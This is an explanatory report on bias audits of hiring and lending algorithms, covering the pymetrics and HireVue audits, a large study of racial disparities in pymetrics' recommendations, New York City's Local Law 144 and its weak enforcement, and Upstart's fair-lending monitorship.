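The in group was far too small for this test, since 50 employees might include only two or three from a minority group. A bias group of 10,000, split evenly among five racial and ethnic groups, has about 2,000 people in each, enough to measure each group's pass rate to within about two percentage points. But these people had applied for other jobs, and balancing them by race and ethnicity does not make them resemble the applicants for the job in question.

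### The 2020 audit

The computer scientist Christo Wilson led the audit in the summer of 2020. Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university a grant of $104,465 in three instalments. Wilson and colleagues received all of the money before they delivered their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result. The company could review drafts for 30 days and have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit the findings or restrict their publication. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems during those 30 days and have the fixes recorded in the publication.

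In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. The audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is also public, except for a section on model training that the auditors redacted at the company's request. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the later academic paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

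The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics, except that the work plan attached to the contract already mentioned feeding the system training data made up entirely of white men.

The company provided its source code and eight notebooks, the working documents in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects. Of those seven, pymetrics had picked five at random from recent work, one came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test, and one came with all its data. The auditors used them to answer five questions:

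- *Did the code calculate impact ratios as the company's documents described?* It did, for men and women and for five racial and ethnic groups.
- *Did the models use race or gender as inputs?* They did not, and the auditors found no obvious proxies such as postcodes.
- *Could a client get a biased model released by supplying skewed data about its employees?* The auditors tried and failed. Every route through the code led to the bias test, and the software either found a model that passed or could not proceed.
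- *Could an employee release a biased model by mistake or on purpose?* Nothing in the software prevented it. The safeguard was a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors considered this reasonable.
- *Did the company's handling of missing data distort the test?* Some people skip games, and the software filled the gaps with the median value. The amount of missing data differed between groups, but when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

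Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to substantial limits on what they had examined. They had agreed with pymetrics beforehand that they would not question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not assess whether the games predicted job performance, or check the tests that pymetrics said it ran each year on data from actual applicants.

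They also could not resolve their doubts about the bias group, which contained only people who had applied to the company's earlier clients and answered an optional survey. An internal pymetrics study found similar response rates across groups, which partly reassured them. Beyond that, they relied on the company's promise to retest each model on its real applicants and replace any that failed.

### HireVue's narrower audit

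HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, commissioned its own audit at about the same time. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the two audits. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation for one assessment and concluded that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination, but it did not test HireVue's models or independently analyse its data. The rest of its work was talking with staff and outsiders about possible improvements, which may have been useful. Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue told Fortune, for *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), that she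 was struck by how far the auditors went to find different kinds of people affected by the algorithms.

HireVue (2021) nevertheless quoted the audit in a press release as concluding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Brookings accuses the company of misrepresenting the audit and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. The press release used ORCAA's own words, so the objection is mainly that the audit covered so little of HireVue's business. A company blog post, HireVue's *Industry leadership*, described the audited assessment as "representative", but Brookings points out that the audit disclaimed being representative of HireVue's models. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) reports that critics widely called the exercise a publicity stunt, and that HireVue defended itself by pointing out that it had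 made the report publicly available. This may be compatible with the nondisclosure complaint if readers had to accept terms before seeing the report.

Both auditors were paid by the company they audited. Brookings thinks it relevant that the more thorough audit came from academics with other means of support, while ORCAA depended directly on clients' fees. Two cases are too few to establish that funding explains the difference in thoroughness. Brookings also faults the Northeastern audit for publishing no bias statistics for the finished models, so readers learned that pymetrics' test worked as described but not how close the models came to failing it.

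### The study of 4.2 million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined how the models affected real applicants. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The company gave the researchers the data under an agreement similar to Northeastern's. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require them to remove confidential information, but it could not edit or veto the research. The agreement described a study of whether the same people were rejected everywhere, with comparisons between groups as an addition.

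The researchers had the model's score and recommendation for each application. They treated "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not read them all. Across the whole dataset, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above 0.8 and consistent with the company's own published analysis.

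The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant on a z-test.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
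| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact. It is not the share of Black applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected, since the models recommended many of those applications. The last row is a better guide to the size of the effect. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

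Hundreds of separate tests will flag some positions by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82.

Comparing each group with whichever group did best in that position can also produce false alarms, because the top group's lead may be partly luck. But these false alarms would affect every group, and only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants and 6 of 748 against Hispanic applicants, so this kind of luck can't explain adverse impact in 82 of 772 positions.

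Some of the largest figures were for the combinations of race and gender that the 2020 audit had left out. Of the applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The corresponding figure for Black men was 35.43%.

### How pooling hides a gap

The pooled ratio can pass even when the ratio for one job fails. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

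| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 68 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 (highest rate) |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 108 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.90 |

Job A's model passes Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, which offsets most of the gap in job B when the data are pooled. The gap is statistically significant in job B alone (z = 2.83) but not in the pooled data (z = 1.21). If the two jobs are at different companies, a Black applicant rejected for job B gains nothing from the higher pass rate for job A.

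Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups when no single job has one. Suppose the model for job C passes 80% of applicants from each group and the model for job D passes 40%. If 80 white applicants apply for job C and 20 for job D, while 20 Black applicants apply for job C and 80 for job D, the pooled pass rates are 72% for white applicants and 48% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting only the pooled ratio is an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the federal guidelines, which the agencies wrote to identify discrimination by a single employer. Grouping the jobs by occupation revealed little more. Of the main occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants, and it contained very few positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black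 applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, even though one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

Testing each position separately gives unreliable results for small positions because they have too few applicants. The study excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Large positions are also more likely to reach statistical significance, which may help explain why about a tenth of the tested positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An auditor can reasonably publish both pooled and per-position figures, but a pooled ratio can't establish that any particular job is free of adverse impact.

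### Why both studies can be right

The 2020 audit established that pymetrics ran the bias test it described, and that its standard process released only models that passed. The 2026 study measured outcomes when different people played the games. A model that passes demographic groups at nearly equal rates in the bias group can still pass them at unequal rates among the applicants for one job. For example, if a model gives higher scores for fast reactions, and the Black applicants for a job are older on average than the white applicants, it may pass a smaller share of the Black applicants than the earlier test suggested. Even a small shift of this kind could lower a model's ratio from 0.82 at release to below 0.8.

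The two studies also covered different models. Wilson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the standard process as it was in summer 2020 and made no claim about models customised for particular clients. The later study used data from eighteen months before the audit to more than two years after it.

The annual retests should have caught models that failed on real applicants. The 2026 study does not show whether the retests missed these positions or caught the problem only after thousands of people had applied. The 2020 auditors relied on the retests to address their doubts about the bias group, but had not examined them and so had no evidence that they worked.

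Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, told Smith (2026), for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she guessed the cause was behaviour in the games acting as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may well play it differently from someone who has always been comfortable. The in group may also contribute if a client's current staff are mostly of one race. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

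### What the outcome data leave open

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, since more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for it among Black applicants. They probably did undercount the positions and people affected, but the ratio in a given position could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race score differently from those who don't.

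They did not test whether the games predict job performance, so an employer might still be able to defend a flagged model as job-related. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative, or whom the employers hired.

The dataset was international, and only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, though more than half gave no country. American employment law may therefore not apply to some of the flagged positions. The four-fifths rule still works as a benchmark for those positions, but failing it would have no legal meaning.

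Other researchers would struggle to check the results because the agreement bars the team from sharing the data and requires them to delete it within 24 hours of the access period ending on 31 December 2025.

### Rejection by every employer

The researchers also studied systemic rejection, which occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them. They suspected that shared software makes this more common. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company.

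Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If four employers each independently rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average in the data, only about 3% of people would be rejected by all four. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from each position's rejection rate. At every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted.

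Some of the excess would arise without shared software, because employers acting separately may still agree that a candidate is weak. To check their baseline, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment matched the prediction for independent decisions. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the quality differences that would lead separate employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor.

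The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52. When the researchers simulated people applying to a random selection of related positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### The company's position and its customers

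The software company Harver bought pymetrics in 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The study does not name any of the 156 employers, so applicants cannot tell which ones used the flagged models.

The company publicly defends the tool by citing yearly audits of pooled data, which it pays the firm BABL AI to conduct to comply with New York City law. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year of the study's data, and reports that the tool passed, with impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. Pymetrics did the calculations, and BABL AI checked the method and samples of the data.

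In the audit of 2024 data, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary written for job applicants, presents this audit as evidence that the assessments are fair. The change since 2022 could be due to better models, a different mix of jobs, or a difference in who was willing to state their race. Race was unknown for about two-thirds of applicants. The pooled figures aren't enough to tell which of these explains the change, or to rule out large gaps between groups in individual jobs.

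Bana had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and told Smith that buyers tend to accept an audit's finding without questioning it. According to HR Dive, she advises employers to find out whom the tool screens out for each position and, ideally, to let a random subset of applicants through regardless of score and see how they perform. An employer would then learn how some of the people its tool would have rejected perform, which it can't learn from the bias group or the records of past recommendations.

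## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

Pymetrics buys yearly audits from BABL AI because New York City requires them. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), employers and employment agencies may use certain software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

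The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers do not have to take any particular action based on an audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Wright and colleagues understand the law to rely on publicity, which lets applicants avoid biased tools and leads employers who fear lawsuits to look for fairer ones, giving vendors a reason to build them.

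The compulsory tests cover sex, race and ethnicity. They leave out disability and age.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, which it finalised in April 2023, this is the case only if the employer does one of three things:

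- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

An employer that gives a résumé score from hiring software 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and a written test 30% each, needs an audit and must disclose how the software treats different groups. Another employer that uses the same software but weights all three criteria equally doesn't have to do either, provided it never lets the score overrule the other two.

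The law protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job. An employer doesn't need an audit to use software for searching a résumé bank or deciding whom to invite to apply, so the sourcing tools that the ICO examined in Britain would fall outside the law. The job must have some connection to an office in the city, or the employment agency must be located there. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, even though the vendor usually trains and maintains the model. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere.

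Industry lobbying helped to shape this definition. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues concluded this in *Auditing Work* (2024) after studying the public comments on the draft rules, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The department published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December. *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), a news digest from the state's accountants' society, NYSSCPA, reports that the original proposal would have required audits from employers using most automated tools, and that the final version covered fewer. The department said it changed the definition in December "to ensure greater focus". The final version widened the meaning of "machine learning" again, but it still exempts a tool that is given no more weight than some other criterion.

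Groves and colleagues also link lobbying to the absence of disability, age and pregnancy from the audits. But the Council's 2021 law already made only sex, race and ethnicity compulsory, so lobbying over the rules can at most explain why the department didn't add other categories.

Ben Fichter, a co-founder of the audit firm ConductorAI, said that many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. However, the law also covers tools that substantially assist those decisions.

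### The required statistics

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios in all. Including the combinations improves on the 2020 audit of pymetrics, which left them out.

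In the city's worked example, a résumé screener assesses 2,571 people of known sex and race. Every impact ratio is above 0.8 except that of Native American women, which is 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and the ratio would have been 0.90 if it had selected one more. Auditors may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here. They must still publish the category's head count and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

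Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. Dividing that rate by the highest rate of any group gives the impact ratio. In the city's example of a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit", 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The law would not stop an employer from using this tool after publishing the result.

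An early draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, while the final rules compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each reduces the whole spread of scores to one number. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they have some interest in what the law requires, but simple arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, a ratio of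 0.70.

### Which data the auditor may use

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on applicants or employees. These records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The department does not require the contributing employers to have hired for the same type of job or to have supplied a minimum share of the data. A bank could therefore publish an audit based almost entirely on a retailer's applicants. Pooling can also conceal adverse impact in individual jobs. In pymetrics' records, Bommasani and colleagues found a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants despite adverse impact in 82 jobs.

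If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain where they came from. According to the department's guide, test data may also be used for employers that do not collect demographic information from applicants, so an audit may involve none of an employer's real applicants.

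The rules also leave much of the audit's design open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Auditors also have to work out what access to the algorithm they need and how to interpret the evidence. They must not have been involved in developing or using the tool, and they cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. They do not need a licence or approval from the city.

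### Publication, notices and penalties

The employer must post the summary on the employment section of its website, or link to it from there, and keep it posted for at least six months after last using the tool. Besides the rates and ratios, the summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, and the number whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool.

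Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process. The rules expressly do not require employers to provide an alternative, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes this as a right to "opt out".

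The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, which is $1,500 a day. They argue that a large employer may have more to fear from publishing its audit results than from the fines. A ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, and no law grants immunity to employers that disclose one. An employer that thinks enforcement is unlikely may therefore choose to risk the fine.

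### Null compliance

To find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to investigate 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a larger list, made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Each student investigated a few employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students searched company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed as a job seeker might, between 24 October and 9 November 2023.

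| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software at all, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the software it uses. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have bought an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives to its output, and only the employer knows that. Wright and colleagues use the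 term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a particular employer has obeyed the law.

The researchers asked employers directly, with help from the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied an audit that the students had not found. Another company said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs to comply, which is the study's only direct evidence that the law changed how an employer hires.

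Documents could be hard to find even when they existed. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers put the information in website footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email. The sample also leans towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff could act quite differently.

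The audits that the students found looked reassuring. After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But they suspect that employers with poor results tend not to publish. People in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have just stopped using the tool. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, even though none of this proves that employers are hiding bad results.

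### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six that included two people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Thirty-one organisations had posted the audits, and eleven firms had carried them out.

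The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Companies without a report may not have broken the law, since some of the software may do little more than store applications and not every company hires in New York. Because of null compliance, nobody outside the companies can tell how many should have published a report but didn't.

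Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. In the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell which. Some of the test data had little connection with hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, apart from chance, so they show near-equal results however the tool behaves. In another case, the test data gave exactly equal selection rates for every group.

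The rules allow audits to use historical data from other employers, and a reader could seldom tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools with many identical figures, which probably came from the same underlying analyses. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, so a reader could not check whether the results applied to the position on offer.

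Many audits got even the simplest required calculation, the impact ratio, wrong. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group. Auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the benchmark. If an auditor excludes a small group with the highest selection rate, every other group's ratio rises. For example, a group selected at a rate of 40% has a ratio of 0.67 when the benchmark rate is 60%, but 0.80 when it is 50%.

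Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios will come from categories as small as the 17 women in the city's example. None appeared in comparisons by sex alone. The finding suggests that a ratio below 0.8 does not always deter an employer from publishing its audit.

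Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no head counts. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of the people assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

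### How missing demographic data can hide a gap

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. The auditor reports how many such people there were and leaves them out of every calculation. If they fared differently from everyone else, the published ratio can be badly wrong. In the following invented example, a tool assesses 500 people, and the auditor doesn't know the race of 100 of them.

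| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race recorded | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Race not recorded | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0.00 |
| Everyone | 125 of 250 (50%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 0.72 |

The audit would report 0.90 and a note that 100 people were of unknown race. The true ratio is 0.72.

An auditor who doesn't know the missing people's race can still work out how far the result might move. Gerchick and colleagues do this by supposing that all *x* people with missing data belong to the group in question. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

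selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

For the Black applicants in the example, the lowest possible rate is 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the highest is 190 ÷ 300, or 63%. If the rate for white applicants stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

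They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because people who leave a form blank will rarely all belong to one group. They also tried assuming that the missing people had the same demographic make-up as the rest. In the example, this would make 50 of the 100 missing people Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.72. Under this assumption, the share of published ratios that could have been below 0.8 drops from 70% to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact, because both count every ratio that could have been below 0.8.

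The employer usually also knows whether the tool selected the people whose race is missing. In the example, it selected 25 of those 100 people (25%), compared with 190 of the 400 whose race is known (47.5%). This gap suggests that the applicants whose race is known are not typical. The selection data also narrow the possible range of the impact ratio. The Black selection rate is lowest, at 90 ÷ 275, if all 75 rejected people of unknown race are Black and none of the 25 selected are, and highest, at 115 ÷ 225, in the reverse case. If the white rate again stays at 50%, the impact ratio must lie between 0.65 and 1.02. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish the selection rate for people whose race is missing, which Local Law 144 does not require.

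The department forbids auditors from using software to guess people's race or sex when that data is missing. This avoids the labelling errors that the ICO criticised in British recruitment tools, but employers must then rely on applicants being willing to answer.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. It also produced the HireVue audits with the matching figures.

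The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits, which it found through the work of the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and several may have concerned the same company. Because all 32 companies had published audits, neither review could detect employers that should have bought an audit but never did.

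According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law, though it could have done both.

The department mainly waited for complaints, and very few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a working helpline would have done little for applicants whose employers posted no notice, because they probably would not know that software had assessed them.

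The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power. The staff also found that the department had taken a small number of enforcement actions, though Gerchick and colleagues had not known of any. The department took these actions with little detail and did not follow up to make sure that companies had fixed the problems.

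The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to complain, train its staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some.

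### A new commissioner in 2026

The department has since gained new leadership and more resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, had brought a more aggressive style in his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the department's budget and staff, and it had a new Research and Analytics Division for investigations involving complex data. Levine's early priorities included pricing, subscription cancellations and algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

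The rules appear to be unchanged. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's undated public page on the law, refers employers only to the 2021 law and the original rule. If nothing has changed, an employer can still avoid an audit by giving the software's score no more weight than another criterion. To check whether an employer does this, investigators would have to see how it makes its decisions. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring cases, the department could demand records that job seekers and researchers cannot obtain.

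## Upstart: a lender's voluntary monitor

New York City's law requires employers to publish impact ratios, but it doesn't require anyone to look for a fairer model when the ratios are low. Between 2020 and 2024, the American online lender Upstart paid an outside team to look for fairer alternatives to its lending model. No law required this, though Upstart agreed only after two advocacy groups accused it of discrimination.

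Upstart's software assesses consumer loan applications for banks and other lenders. Its machine-learning model uses credit records and information about education, including which college an applicant attended.

### From a paired test to a monitor

In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center published a paired test of Upstart's price quotes for a hypothetical borrower, varying only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black school, would pay nearly $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The public radio station WSHU (2020) reported that the loan was for $30,000 and that a graduate of New Mexico State University's Las Cruces campus, where many students are Hispanic, would also pay more.

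The test indicated that the choice of college affected this borrower's price. It could not establish how Black applicants fared overall, because the model also uses many other inputs. Upstart disputed the findings.

A week later, five Democratic senators asked Upstart to prove that it tested its model for disparate impact (Banking Dive, 2020). In July, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, wrote to Upstart that its algorithm probably violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020).

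The three parties reached an agreement on 1 December 2020. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) made the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax the independent monitor. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, about seventeen times what pymetrics paid for its audit, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The monitor could demand the data it needed, but it could demand source code only to the extent that its tests reasonably required. All three parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say on the content, except that it could not publish how Upstart had scored on any test.

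The two groups also promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted, and Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain the right to sue, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt it.

Before any testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, Upstart treats it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for those other colleges. A college whose students are 60% Hispanic gets no adjustment, although federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving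 if 25% of its students are Hispanic.

The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure what the revisions had changed, so it never determined whether Upstart's original use of college data had harmed Black applicants.

### Estimating race and comparing outcomes

Relman Colfax worked with the analytics firm Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*.

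Outside mortgage lending, American lenders usually have no record of applicants' race. The monitor used estimates that Upstart already held, which came from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines a person's surname and location to give a probability of belonging to each racial or ethnic group. The monitor then counted each person partly in several groups, in proportion to those probabilities:

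approval rate for a group = sum of approved applicants' probabilities ÷ sum of all applicants' probabilities

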